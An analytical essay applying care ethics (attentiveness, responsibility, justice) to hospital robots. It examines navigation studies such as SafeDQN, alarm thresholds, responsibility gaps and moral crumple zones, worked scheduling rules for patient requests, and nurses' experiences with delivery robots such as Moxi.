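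Other researchers make the weight depend on how a person moves. *Stranger Danger! Identifying and Avoiding Unpredictable Pedestrians in RL-based Social Robot Navigation (2024)* modified an existing learned policy to single out people whose movements are hard to predict. Collisions fell by 82% compared with the original policy, and in the most difficult cases the robot spent up to 19 percentage points less of its time in people's personal space. In a hospital corridor, a policy like this might well give the man with the new hip more room because his steps are irregular. But it would always respond by avoiding him, whereas the nurse in the corridor saw the same unsteadiness as a reason to go to him.

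Newer systems can take in much more of a scene. *G2-Nav* (Liao, Lan and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model, a neural network that interprets images and text together, to assess the people around a robot and the ground it could cross. The software converts the model's assessment into a costmap, a grid in which each cell holds the penalty for driving there. The model doesn't steer the robot directly, because a system that goes straight from images to movement can be unpredictable and hard to inspect. Liao and colleagues report safe and socially compliant navigation in real-world experiments. A model of this kind could perhaps recognise that an old man is gripping a rail and looks frightened, but once converted into a number on the grid, that observation can only affect how close the robot drives to him.

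### An estimate of how ill a patient is

*Social Navigation for Mobile Robots in the Emergency Department* (Taylor, Matsumoto and colleagues, 2021) is the most direct attempt to encode a patient's need in navigation software. It presents SafeDQN, a system designed to keep supply-delivery robots from interrupting teams that are treating high-acuity (severely ill) patients, such as those having a heart attack. A robot cannot measure acuity directly, but emergency staff had told the researchers that the sickest patients usually have more people around them, and the researchers added that those people tend to move faster.

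SafeDQN turns these two observations into a formula:

acuity score = v × P / (1 + T)

Here v is the average speed of movement in a video of the patient's treatment, P is the largest number of people visible at once, and T is the number of patients under treatment in the department. If the average speed is 0.5, six people are visible and the department has nine patients, the score is 0.5 × 6 / (9 + 1), or 0.3. If ten more patients arrive, the score falls to 0.15, although nothing about this patient has changed.

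The formula measures how much attention a patient is already receiving. This is sensible for a robot whose only job is to avoid interrupting staff. But it fails as a measure of need when attentiveness matters most, because a patient deteriorating quietly on a hallway trolley, with nobody beside her, scores close to zero.

The robot learned its route across a grid by trial and error, using rewards and penalties. It gained 1 point for reaching the goal and lost 0.04 for an ordinary step, 0.15 for passing a low-acuity patient, and 0.30 for passing a high-acuity patient. It lost 0.25 for returning to a square it had already visited, almost as much as for disturbing the treatment of someone critically ill. If later penalties count as much as earlier ones, the robot scores higher by taking up to six extra steps to avoid one high-acuity patient.

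Taylor and colleagues had no video from real emergency departments, so they collected 689 short clips from YouTube, many from television series such as *Boston Med*. They labelled 139 clips as high acuity and 550 as low acuity based on how many people detection software counted in each. They do not describe any clinician judging how ill the patients were. The test could therefore show whether the robot avoided crowded bedsides, but not whether it avoided the sickest patients.

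Taylor and colleagues placed five clips of each kind at random on four simulated maps and compared SafeDQN with random movement and with two standard route-finding methods, A* and Dijkstra, which ignore acuity. SafeDQN incurred significantly fewer high-acuity penalties than either standard method, but the effects were small (r = 0.08 and 0.14). Most of the visible difference comes from one combination of map and motion measure, where SafeDQN averaged 0.3 such penalties per run, A* 1.0 and Dijkstra 1.5. In the other seven combinations, all three averaged 0.3 or less. On that map, SafeDQN also passed more low-acuity patients, so its total of 1.7 penalties was slightly higher than the other two totals. They also report that SafeDQN's routes were shorter, which is puzzling because A* and Dijkstra search for the shortest route. The methods may not have faced identical layouts.

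Taylor and colleagues also suggest that a department with many severely ill patients might need a higher threshold for high acuity so the robot can still get through. A patient could then lose her protection because the patients around her were just as ill. Nurses also have to set priorities when a department is full, but they don't conclude that anyone has become less ill.

They planned to test SafeDQN on a physical robot in a medical training centre. A survey of learned methods, *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots (2025)*, still lists it. Angelique Taylor's later work took another direction. In *Rapidly Built Medical Crash Cart! (2025)*, Taylor, Tanjim and colleagues built a robotic version of the trolley that holds emergency equipment. *Human-Robot Teaming Field Deployments (2025)* measured how such carts affect workload in medical training. The carts guide staff to the items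 they need, which does not require a robot to judge how ill the patient is.

Machine perception at the bedside has become much more detailed. *TRACER (2026)* used about 60,000 camera-hours from eight intensive-care rooms at Stanford Hospital, covering 280 patients. It tested nine vision-language models on 397 one-minute clips, in which one person had labelled 15 kinds of action and a second person had checked the labels. This is a far better test than a set of television clips labelled by head count. But the labels record only actions, and a nurse may lean over a bed for many reasons.

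### Whether the function is enough

Kimani argues that no improvement in detection would amount to attentiveness. Companion robots such as Paro respond to preset stimuli and offer everyone the same comfort, whatever is wrong, so they do not recognise the individual. Schlicht and Räker (2023), in *A context-specific analysis of ethical principles relevant for AI-assisted decision-making*, note a similar worry in the nursing literature that a patient's individuality could gradually disappear except for the parts a system can measure.

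A ward manager could reply that patients need the function and can do without the recognition. If a patient falls at three in the morning, a working sensor will help him more than a devoted nurse at the other end of the building. Kimani accepts that monitoring devices help prevent crises, that machines do not tire, and that sensors may pick up patterns no human could perceive. In her example, a robot detects distress in an elderly person with dementia and soothes them with sounds and movements. She objects that the resulting calm hides the loss of a human carer's work. The manager could fairly ask what harm this does if the patient really is content.

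The answer depends on what the function includes. A pad can detect that someone has left a bed. But if the function is to find out what a patient needs, a robot that calms the person with dementia as instructed could still fail by the manager's own standard, because the agitation may have come from pain that continues and that nobody has investigated. This objection does not depend on whether machines can recognise persons.

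The bed-alarm trials raise another problem for the functional reply. A signal protects a patient only if someone treats it as a reason to go to her, which is the second half of Tronto's definition. A hospital that installs alarms still depends on its nurses to respond this way, and false alarms may be making them less likely to do so. Kimani also expects nurses who rely on sensors to gradually lose the ability to see needs that the sensors do not cover. This is plausible, but she supports it with an analogy to doctors who depend on test results and offers no measurements of nurses.

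### The ethics of thresholds

In 2022, Rajamäki and Helin of Laurea University of Applied Sciences in Finland interviewed a lawyer, a practical nurse, the head of a robotics company, a relative of an elderly person, and a technology consultant for *Ethics and Accountability of Care Robots*. They conclude that ethical attention should go to threshold values and training data, and that the dilemmas philosophers discuss will not arise for care robots.

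The head of the robotics company, who made most of the argument, thinks a robot should face only yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to call for help. A wrong decision would then mean that the robot had misread its surroundings, and the ethical question would be how probable an emergency must be before it acts. The consultant added that perfect accuracy is practically impossible, so somebody has to choose an acceptable error rate.

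This claim holds for the choice between the rows of the table above. A high threshold leaves two of the five urgent patients without an alarm, while a low one takes nurses away from other patients about 300 times. No technical fact settles which is better. The Melbourne committee made a similar choice when it voted for a margin of two falls per 1,000 bed days. With a margin of one, reducing alarms would have failed the test, and with a margin of four, eliminating them would have passed. The committee at least decided openly, although the trial report does not mention any patients among its members.

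Rajamäki and Helin also contradict themselves about the effect of setting a threshold too high. In their results, they write that it makes the robot dismiss emergencies, but in their conclusions they write that it causes false alarms and that a threshold set too low endangers the patient. This is probably a slip, but a technician who followed the conclusions would try to make a ward safer by adjusting the threshold in the wrong direction.

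Five interviews are too few to show that the other ethical problems are unreal, and the interview with the nurse is evidence against that conclusion. The nurse said that robots cannot take a patient's personal situation or history into account, and that patients will not feel safe with predefined parameters and answers. Even a well-chosen threshold is of little use if it applies to the wrong quantity. No setting on a bed alarm would have helped the man with cancer, who was sitting on his bed when the physician-assistant came in.

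## Responsibility: taking on a need and being liable for a failure

An alarm can alert staff that a patient may need help, but someone still has to go to her and make sure the problem is resolved. Tronto calls this second step responsibility, while Landuyt's engineers mostly used the word to mean liability when a robot fails. Hospital staff use it in both ways and in at least two more, so a rule that an engineer labels "responsibility" may cover only one of these meanings.

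### Four senses of the word

- Taking on a need means treating someone else's need as one's own to deal with. A nurse about to go home hears that a patient has lost his hearing aid and phones the ward he came from, although nobody gave her the job.
- The duty of a role is what a job requires of whoever holds it. The nurse on the medicines round has to check each patient's identity, however well she knows them.
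- Accountability means having to explain and justify what one did. A manager asks why a patient got an antibiotic two hours late, and the nurse has to give reasons.
- Legal liability means that the law can make a person or an organisation pay for harm. A hospital compensates a visitor who slipped on a wet floor.

Kimani (2026), in *Cared for But Not Cared About?*, separates the first sense from the third. For her, responsibility is a forward-looking obligation to make sure that a need gets met, while accountability requires identifiable people to answer for what they did or failed to do. In her example, an anxious student talks to a university's chatbot at midnight, feels better and falls asleep, but nobody has judged how serious the distress is or taken charge of what happens next. Nothing has gone wrong yet, so nobody is to blame, but responsibility in the first sense is already missing.

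A machine rule can express part of a role's duty, because many duties require an action when a condition is met. It can help with accountability by storing a record, but a person has to justify what the record shows. It cannot take on liability, because a robot has no money to pay damages, and product and AI law applies to people and organisations.

Taking on a need is the hardest sense of responsibility to encode. A rule can make a robot do what a responsible person would usually do first, but it covers only the actions somebody wrote down. A person who has taken on a need also does whatever else it turns out to require.

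### A patient on the floor

Suppose a delivery robot comes round a corner at 2:40 a.m. and detects a woman lying on the floor outside a bathroom. It is carrying an antibiotic that a patient at the far end of the ward needs at 3:00. Both nurses on duty are with other patients.

If a nurse had found the woman, her role would have required her to check for injuries before anyone moved the woman, call for help and write up the fall. Taking on the need would have meant doing more, such as fetching a blanket, learning that the woman had rung her bell for twenty minutes before trying to reach the toilet alone, and asking the day staff to move her to a closer bed. The next morning, the ward manager would want to know why nobody had answered the bell. If the woman had broken her hip, her family might claim compensation.

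An engineer has to decide in advance what the robot will do. Three simple rules show the options:

| Rule | What it leaves undone | Who is in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Stop and send an alert | Nobody may read the alert, and the antibiotic is late | Nobody, until a nurse reads it |
| Send an alert and continue | The woman is alone again | Whoever receives the alert, perhaps without knowing it |
| Stay and repeat the alert until a human acknowledges it | The nurse who acknowledges it may not come, and the antibiotic waits | Whoever pressed the button, wherever she is |

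The second rule seems callous, but it may be the best of them if the antibiotic is urgent and the robot cannot help the woman by staying. A porter who walked on for that reason would at least have told her that help was coming and looked for a nurse on the way.

The third rule has the advantage of recording a name. However, a nurse who presses "acknowledge" from another bedside might mean that she is on her way, that she has seen the message, or that she wants the noise to stop. An engineer could remove this ambiguity by requiring her to tap her badge on the robot, which would show that somebody had reached the woman but would also keep the robot in the corridor longer. None of the three rules would lead anyone to ask about the unanswered bell.

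### Limits, handovers and timers

Engineers can encode limits on a robot's authority fairly easily. They can keep a medicine drawer locked until a nurse presents her badge, and program the robot so that it cannot cancel its own alert. *Working With AI and Robotic Systems While Preserving Clinical Judgement* (Sengul, Yilmaz Akyaz and colleagues, 2026) reports on focus groups with 38 intensive-care nurses in Istanbul, who wanted limits of this kind. They did not want robots to independently give medication, touch patients directly or enter patients' spaces unsupervised.

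A handover is harder to design. Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe describe a hypothetical "wee-bot" that collects urine samples from children on chemotherapy, so that nurses avoid contact with toxins that can pass through the skin. The robot drives to the child's room, where a nurse must indicate that she is present. It takes the sample from the toilet or waste bin, returns to the nurse and checks again that she is there. She then sends the robot to the laboratory or has it run the test, and she remains responsible for getting the result to the oncologist.

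The wee-bot cannot finish its job without a nurse, which keeps a human in charge. But Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe also report that nurses often have no time to put on protective clothing for this task. A nurse that busy might confirm her presence and walk away. The robot can verify her response but cannot tell whether she is paying attention to the child.

Escalation timers deal with alerts that nobody answers. For the woman on the floor, the software might alert her nurse, wait 60 seconds, alert the second nurse, wait another 60 seconds and then call the night coordinator. If each misses one alert in ten, and the misses are independent, all three will miss the same alert only once in 1,000 alerts.

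The three colleagues' missed alerts are unlikely to be independent, because the same emergency can occupy everyone. Suppose that one alert in 20 arrives during a crisis, when each person misses nine alerts out of ten. At other times, each misses about 6%. Each person still misses one alert in ten overall, but about one alert in 27 is now missed by all three. Adding a fourth colleague from the same ward would help much less than adding someone the crisis does not affect.

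### What an event log can settle

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka have proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box" that records what the robot sensed and did, like an aircraft's flight recorder. After the fall, such a log could establish whether the robot sent an alert and whose phone acknowledged it. For example, it might show that the robot detected a person at 2:41, sent an alert two seconds later and received an acknowledgement from a particular nurse's phone within a minute.

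The robot's log would not settle whether the nurse was right to stay with the patient she was already treating, or whether two nurses were enough for the ward. It would also omit anything the robot's sensors and software missed. If the software had classified the woman as a bag of laundry, the log would show only an obstacle that the robot had avoided.

Logs also record some people's actions in more detail than others'. The robot records the time of the nurse's response but not the meeting at which managers decided how many robots she would supervise, so investigators who start with the log will examine the nurse's actions first.

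### The responsibility gap

In 2004, Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that with some machines an investigation would find nobody who deserved the blame. His argument has five steps:

1. People can justly be responsible only for what they control, so they must know the relevant facts and be able to choose between alternatives.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator. The operator answers for what the machine does within its specification, and the manufacturer answers for departures from it.
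3. A machine that learns during use changes the rules by which it acts, so the manufacturer can no longer predict its behaviour. If it learns by trial and error, some errors are unavoidable.
4. Often the operator cannot supervise it either, because the machine has more information or works too fast, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

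In one of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves battery power, then runs into a small child and injures him. Matthias thinks society cannot realistically give up learning machines, so morality and law must find a way to address the responsibility gap.

The third step does not apply to the rules in the table above, because somebody wrote them, and Matthias accepts that the programmer of a conventional program can rightly be held responsible for its errors. If the robot sends an alert and drives on, and the woman lies there for half an hour, there is no responsibility gap in his sense. A learned policy is harder to assess because nobody can tell by reading it whether the robot will recognise a person under a blanket. But if the learning stopped before the robot reached the ward, the manufacturer could at least have tested it with people lying on floors. The argument is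 strongest for a robot that keeps learning on the ward.

Even then, people controlled earlier decisions. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling a self-adjusting lift without proper warnings, but he treats this as a separate point. For a hospital, it may be the main point. The woman's family could reasonably ask why managers chose to put an unpredictable machine among frail patients, since the managers controlled that choice. A hospital also doesn't need such a robot in the way that planetary exploration, one of Matthias's examples, might need a learning machine, because it can send a porter instead.

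A defender of Matthias could reply that a robot might fail even if managers chose it carefully, on good test results, and that nobody would then deserve blame. But hospitals already have accidents that are nobody's fault, and Matthias himself says that society shares their costs through insurance and taxes. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses the term "deflationists" for philosophers who think existing institutions can absorb the remaining uncertainty. They have a good case about money, since an insurer can pay for the woman's hip operation. But she could receive that payment without learning why nobody came.

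*The Accountability Horizon* also lists proposals that fall between deflationism and the view that the gap is permanent. Tigard develops a forward-looking responsibility to correct what went wrong, and Goetze argues that people can answer vicariously for machines they are morally entangled with. Both seem to relax the first step of the argument, since a person can put things right or answer for a machine without having controlled what it did. Matthias has since turned to corporate power, telling The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple.

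### The moral crumple zone

Someone may get the blame for a failure even if nobody deserves it. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, argues that the blame often falls on the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over the system. The operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

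One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, which disabled the autopilot, and the pilots suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. The crew responded wrongly to a recoverable stall. French investigators listed several causes, including training and the aircraft's feedback to the pilots, but American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

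Elish traces part of the problem to certification. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over, so when the handover goes badly, only the pilot can have failed. A hospital could make the same mistake by counting a robot as safe whenever its alert reaches a nurse's phone within five seconds.

A nurse might supervise six delivery robots while looking after her own patients. If each robot asks for help five times an hour, she gets a request every two minutes on average. Walking to each robot to see what is wrong might take two minutes, which would fill the whole hour, so she answers from her phone. Most requests are about trolleys and closed doors. If she also taps "acknowledge" on a request about a woman on the floor, the log records the nurse as the person who acknowledged it.

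The nurse probably lacked the control that Matthias's first condition requires for blame, because she had no realistic chance to learn the facts. Responsibility still lies with whoever chose the number of robots per nurse and whoever designed an alert for a fallen patient that looked like an alert for a trolley. Elish's account predicts that people will focus on the nurse anyway, since the robot did what its designers intended and the message was on her screen.

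That prediction is uncertain for hospitals. In Elish's medical case, the Therac-25 radiation machine of the 1980s gave massive overdoses in six known accidents, and the blame fell on the manufacturer and its software rather than the technicians. She suggests this was because the technicians could not have known that the machine had malfunctioned, and because the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. Hospitals may also investigate a fall slowly and out of the news, which could protect the nurse. Elish studied a few famous accidents and public perceptions of them, mainly in the United States, so her work shows how blame can shift but not how often it does. She also doesn't claim that operators are always blameless. A nurse who had time to go to the woman and ignored the alert would deserve some of the blame.

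### Who caregivers expect to answer

Nurses readily bring up blame, as did the caregivers in the 2026 survey by Londoño and colleagues. One of the Istanbul nurses said that if nurses followed an AI recommendation without questioning it and a patient was harmed, "the fault is ours". Sengul and colleagues conclude that these nurses see authority and accountability as inseparable. Because they expect to answer for a decision, they want to be able to question, delay or override the machine. The nurses were discussing invented scenarios, and 35 of the 38 rarely or never used AI for problems in intensive care.

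Other nurses are less sure who would be held responsible for a failure. In *Are nurses and patients willing to work with service robots in healthcare?*, 11 nurses were uncertain how roles would be divided between them and the robots, and one asked, "Who will be accountable if something goes wrong?" A nurse in *Implementing ethical aspects in the development of a robotic system* thought the nurse would be liable if poor control of the robot caused the failure. *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, a review of 40 studies of robots in hospitals, found two that reported conflicting views, in which some people held hospital staff responsible and others the robot companies.

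*Robotic surgery*, a survey, suggests a reason for the disagreement. In it, 61.8% of participants said the manufacturer would be to blame for a freak malfunction outside the doctor's control, and medical professionals were more likely than others to say so. The Istanbul nurse, by contrast, was talking about a recommendation she could have checked. People may largely agree that blame should follow control but disagree about how much control a nurse has.

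Nursing literature often assigns responsibility to nurses in advance. *What Does Moral Agency Mean for Nurses* places responsible use of AI "squarely" with them. *Artificial intelligence literacy in nursing* reports the American Nurses Association's position that AI may assist nurses' judgement but not replace it, and that nurses should be accountable for the outcome. This position defends nurses' authority at the bedside, but Kimani points out they have little authority over how such systems are designed, bought or deployed. The Association's position resembles the American aviation rule Elish cites, which makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flight the autopilot controls.

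Managers can also shift blame onto the machine. *It's the AI's fault, not mine* describes how Stanford Medical Center distributed its first COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. Only seven of more than 1,300 resident physicians received doses, although some administrators and remote workers were on the list. The hospital's leaders apologised and blamed the oversight on "very complex algorithms". Blaming the algorithm, like blaming a nurse, draws attention away from the people who chose the system.

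### Responsibility arranged around the robot

Vallès-Peris and Domènech (2021), in *Caring in the in-between*, argue that hospitals and public bodies also have to arrange responsibility among the people around a care robot, because neither technical design nor strong law is enough to make the robot responsible. Their argument draws on research that began in 2015 at a children's hospital in Barcelona. Sixty six-year-olds helped design a robot, and the researchers held focus groups with 22 nurses, 22 volunteers and 10 relatives, and interviewed three physicians and 11 roboticists.

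The children typically imagined being sad when alone in hospital and happy when with relatives or staff, and they pictured a helpful robot among other people. Vallès-Peris and Domènech therefore assess the whole network of relationships that a robot enters. They describe a mother outside an operating theatre who strokes the robot pet that her child had been holding ten minutes earlier. Assessing only the robot's interactions with children would miss that it is now calming her.

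Under their proposal, local public health systems would monitor care robots, including those in pilot projects. Staff, patients and relatives would help set priorities, and hospitals would introduce robots in small, reversible steps and accept that this takes longer. A hospital might start by running delivery robots in one corridor during the day, review every alert about a fallen patient with the nurses who received it, and reduce the number of robots per nurse if alerts went unanswered. This would address staffing decisions that no rule inside the robot can change.

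The paper sets out a proposal and does not test whether hospitals that follow it handle failures better. The robots in Barcelona were pets, therapy aids and telepresence systems, which are unlikely to find a patient on the floor at night. Involving more people can also make it harder to say who should answer for a failure, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls the problem of many hands. Kimani holds that many people and systems may share in an action, but an institution still has to assign accountability for it. In the case of the woman outside the bathroom, the hospital would have to name someone on each shift who is free to come when the robot calls, and a manager who answers for the number of robots on the ward.

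## Justice: fair shares and equal treatment

A nurse who helps one patient uses time that another patient might have needed more. Attentiveness and responsibility both concern one patient at a time, so neither determines whom a nurse or a robot should help first. That is a question of justice, a value that care ethicists originally defined their approach against.

### From opposition to "caring with"

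The dispute began in psychology, where Lawrence Kohlberg held that people mature morally by moving towards universal principles. Girls scored lower than boys in his studies. Carol Gilligan, his former student, answered that his model left out a second, equally legitimate way of reasoning. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Care Ethics* retells her example of two children who consider whether a man named Heinz should steal an overpriced drug to save his wife. Jake reasons that Heinz should steal it because the right to life outranks the right to property. Amy worries that Heinz will go to prison and leave his wife in a new predicament, and she expects the druggist to help once someone explains the situation.

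Jake's reasoning is easy to program, because software can compare two claims and choose the larger. On a ward, Amy might ask a thirsty patient whether he minds waiting while the nurse helps a man in pain next door. He would probably agree, and would then be doing his neighbour a favour rather than losing his place in a queue.

Gilligan later argued that care and justice fit together, and the philosopher Virginia Held (2004) explains how they might in *Care and Justice in the Global Context*. An ethic of justice is concerned with impartial principles that apply to everyone, while the ethics of care is concerned with particular people, their needs and their trust in one another. Held places justice within care, which she had already called the wider framework in *The Meshing of Care and Justice* (1995). For example, parents of several children ought to treat each one fairly, and institutions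 that provide care ought to protect the rights of the people they look after. Held gives care priority over justice in contexts of care, but gives justice priority in the law.

Her main argument is that justice depends on care, because nobody would survive childhood without it, whereas care can exist without justice, as it did in traditional families. This dependence doesn't show that care should take priority when the two conflict. Justice also depends on food, and few people conclude that food matters more than justice. The political theorist Daniel Engster, in *Care and Justice*, thinks care ethics can support a complete theory of justice but may not be the best guide when people's interests conflict sharply. Two patients who need the same robot at the same time have this kind of conflict, though usually a small one.

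Tronto rejected the idea that care and justice are opposed. In *Caring Democracy* (2013), she added a fifth stage of care, "caring with", to her original four. This stage requires the ways of meeting needs to be consistent with "democratic commitments to justice, equality, and freedom for all" (quoted in *Designing for Care*). In *The Political Dimension of Care. An Interview with Joan Tronto* (2021), she told Casalini and Re that equating equality with sameness is simplistic, since needs and abilities differ between people and over a lifetime. She wants citizens to keep reconsidering who should care for whom. On a ward, this might give patients and porters a say in the order in which a robot answers calls.

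Doore and Yockey (2024), in *Escaping the Benevolent Artificial Physician*, propose adding justice, transparency and dignity to the four values of CCVSD. They borrow Held's idea of meshing care with justice, and they want transparency so that people can check for unfair access and biased data. They also want checks to continue after installation, and they explain why with a short story in which a corporation buys a hospital and turns its considerately designed robots towards profit. The story illustrates how a system's values might shift, but not how a design team could recognise an unjust robot.

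### Four demands in one word

Suppose a robot carries water to twelve patients. One is about to have surgery and must not drink, and another has a fever and needs three jugs. Treating everyone alike would mean bringing one jug to each patient at ten o'clock, even to these two. An engineer can program this rule easily and an inspector can check it, which may be part of why Landuyt's engineers equated justice with a standard solution.

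Giving by need would deal with both of them. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay builds need into her principle of justice and adds that people who provide care are owed resources and opportunities too. Her addition draws attention to the burdens on staff. Somebody on the ward has to refill the robot's tank, move chairs out of its way and wait while it turns round, and this work may always fall to the same healthcare assistant.

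Justice also means not excluding anyone. A patient who cannot use her hands might receive the amount of water she needs and still go thirsty because the robot leaves the jug on her table and drives away.

*Beyond the Metal Flesh* (2023), which combines medical ethics with AI ethics, observes that health systems have no single universal way to distribute resources justly and use several methods together to set priorities. A robot's software can also combine methods, but someone has to choose the combination.

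### A toy hospital with three rooms

*Towards a Framework Combining Machine Ethics and Machine Explainability* (Baum, Hermanns and Speith, 2019) describes a hypothetical hospital simple enough to show such a choice in full. One robot looks after up to three patients in separate rooms, and hallways connect the rooms with a charging station. The robot uses one unit of energy for each unit of distance it travels. Once it starts charging, it does not stop until the battery is full. At each decision it can answer a request or go to charge. Requests range from a glass of water to resuscitation.

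Baum and colleagues hide each request's priority from the robot because patients might otherwise mark everything as urgent to be served first. The robot instead works from the probabilities of each request's possible meanings. This protects honest patients from those who exaggerate. But if the probabilities come from each patient's past requests, the robot could give a low rank to a patient with chest pain because she has been asking for water all week.

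In this example, unlike in their setting, a nurse assigns each request an urgency that the robot can read. Patient A wants water, has waited 20 minutes and has an urgency of 1. Patient B wants pain relief, has waited 5 minutes and has an urgency of 3. Patient C also needs help but cannot press the call button.

With *u* for urgency and *w* for minutes waited, an engineer could use any of these rules:

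| Rule | Whom the robot serves first | Result |
|---|---|---|
| First come, first served | The patient with the largest *w* | A (20 against 5) |
| Strict priority | The patient with the largest *u*; if tied, the largest *w* | B (3 against 1) |
| Urgency times waiting time | The patient with the largest *u × w* | A (20 against 15), but B after another 2.5 minutes |
| Max-min | The first patient in the order that leaves the worst-off patient as well off as possible | A or B, depending on the measure of "well off" |

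Under the third rule, the order can reverse even if neither patient's need changes, because B's score grows three times as fast as A's. After *t* more minutes, A's score is 20 + *t* and B's is 3 × (5 + *t*), or 15 + 3*t*. Both reach 22.5 when *t* is 2.5. A gets water first if the robot finishes its previous job in two minutes, but B gets pain relief first if it takes three.

The result also depends on what the urgency numbers mean. Strict priority uses only their order, but an engineer who multiplies them assumes that pain relief is exactly three times as urgent as water. If the nurse had given B a 2, B would have overtaken A after ten minutes, and with a 5, B would have been ahead from the start. Staff who write 1, 2 or 3 on a form seldom mean such exact ratios. They may also disagree about the number. Casalini and Re point out that doctors and nurses can have conflicting ideas of what a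 patient needs.

The max-min rule compares whole orders of service instead of individual requests:

chosen order = the order *a* with the largest value of min *W*ᵢ(*a*)

Here *W*ᵢ(*a*) is how well patient *i* fares under order *a*, and "min" is the value for the patient who fares worst. The rule resembles the political philosopher John Rawls's idea that a just society should judge its inequalities by their effect on the worst off.

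Suppose each delivery takes six minutes, and a patient's hardship is urgency multiplied by total wait (*W* is the negative of this). If the robot goes to A first, A's hardship is 26 and B's is 3 × 17, or 51. If it goes to B first, B's hardship is 3 × 11, or 33, and A's is 32. The greatest hardship is 51 when A goes first and 33 when B does, so the robot should go to B. But if hardship means waiting time alone, the longest wait is 26 minutes when A goes first and 32 when B does, so the robot should go to A. Somebody has to decide what counts as hardship before the robot can apply the rule of protecting the worst-off patient.

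First come, first served treats requests alike and gives nobody a reason to exaggerate. Strict priority responds to need, but if a more urgent call arrived every six minutes, the robot would never bring A any water. Multiplying priority by waiting time prevents that, but a long wait for water can then outweigh a short wait in pain. Because each rule can be defended, whoever picks the formula, even a scheduling engineer, is making a judgement about justice.

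None of the rules can select Patient C, because she has no urgency score and no recorded wait. Even the max-min rule picks the worst-off patient only from those who have made a request. If C has been lying in pain for 40 minutes and a nurse would have rated her a 3, her hardship is 120, far more than that of either other patient. The original toy robot has the same limitation. It models uncertainty about what a request means, but does not estimate whether someone has been unable to make one.

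An engineer could program the robot to visit any patient whom nobody has visited for an hour. This would help only if the robot could tell on arrival that C was in trouble. In Proof News' *Can Robots Help Busy Nurses?*, Ross Koppel, a professor of medical informatics, says that robots cannot see a patient struggling or hear someone gasping, as a nurse walking down a hallway can. He probably underestimates what machines could detect, but a delivery robot doesn't normally have instructions to look for such signs. If the robot takes over bringing A's glass of water, the nurse who would have carried it may also no longer pass C's door.

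### The patient in the far room

The battery adds an unintended inequality. Baum and colleagues suggest three rules for the robot. It must answer high-priority requests. If a request has low priority and the battery cannot cover the trip and the return to the charging station, it must charge. Otherwise, it may either answer or charge.

Baum and colleagues want fixed rules because a robot that simply maximised expected benefit might abandon a patient who needed resuscitation. If it expected several emergencies later, it might go to charge instead, since a full battery could save more people. They think the robot ought to help the patient in front of it, partly because people would not trust a machine that turned away. Someone who counts every life equally could object that the later patients will need help just as much.

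Suppose two patients ask for water while the robot is beside the charging station with eight units of energy left. A round trip to the nearer room takes six units, and a round trip to the farther room takes ten. The robot may serve the nearer patient immediately, but it has to charge fully before it can serve the other. If this happens often, the patient in the farther room will wait longer for water, even though the rule mentions neither the patient nor the room. Moving the charging station might help more than rewriting the rule.

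### Who steps aside

A robot can also place an unfair burden on some staff. In *Robots in organizations*, Mutlu and Forlizzi (2008) observed how staff at one hospital worked with an autonomous delivery robot and found large differences between units. Staff in the medical units had little tolerance for interruptions, thought the robot's drawbacks outweighed its benefits, and had to deal with breakdowns when traffic and clutter blocked its path. Many resisted it. Staff in the postpartum units, which care for mothers and newborns, made the same robot part of their routine and social life.

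The robot behaved the same way on every unit. *How do people react to a robot colleague?*, a blog post that reproduces part of a New Scientist report on the study, quotes a member of staff who objected to standing aside for patients while the robot "just barrels right on". Some staff kicked it. Forlizzi later told Scienceline, for *Artificial emotional intelligence* (2013), that caregivers on a cancer ward had kicked and cursed at a transport robot that staff elsewhere decorated and serenaded. She thought they were projecting the stress of their surroundings onto it. That may be part of the explanation, but Mutlu and Forlizzi also found practical differences in workload and space, so identical behaviour burdened the medical units more.

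These findings are early support for what Landuyt calls "contextual calibration", or adjusting a robot to the place where it works. But they come from one hospital and one old robot, and better navigation might have removed some of the complaints.

The experience of MultiCare, a hospital group in Washington state, suggests that newer robots can still cause similar problems. From 2023 it tried up to 14 Moxi robots, which stand five feet tall and weigh 300 pounds. Nurses told Proof News that Moxi got lost, called for help at lift buttons and eventually needed a human handler. One robot wedged a nurse into the corner of a lift, and she had to ride to the robot's floor before she could get out. One hospital stopped using Moxi in July 2024 and another in August 2025.

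The Moxi robots arrived while overworked nurses were asking MultiCare to hire colleagues to cover their breaks. One nurse took the purchase to mean that robots were worth spending money on and nurses weren't. MultiCare says it brought in Moxi to support its nurses. Diligent Robotics, which makes Moxi, says these early deployments helped it improve how the robot uses lifts. If so, MultiCare's nurses put up with faults for the benefit of hospitals that bought the robot later.

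Tronto uses the term "privileged irresponsibility" for the way well-placed people can buy care, leave the work to others and avoid answering for its quality. Something similar can happen when managers choose a robot and ward staff have to free it from corners. Laurel Riek, who studies human-robot interaction, told Proof News that healthcare workers inevitably end up babysitting such machines, for example by charging their batteries. MultiCare is weak evidence that this is inevitable, because the nurses there who spoke to the press were unhappy with both the robot and their staffing. Diligent reports that its robots have completed more than 1.3 million tasks across over 25 hospital systems. Proof News contacted 14 hospitals, of which five confirmed that they still used Moxi and the others did not reply.

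The number of tasks a robot completes is a poor measure of who benefits. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) argues that researchers should look at when staff gain free time and for how long, not at the number of robot trips. A robot that spares a nurse 20 two-minute walks saves her 40 minutes of walking, but if it also interrupts her 20 times to unload it, she may never have ten uninterrupted minutes to sit with a patient. The paper also finds that the evidence on staff capacity is less mature than the research on routing.

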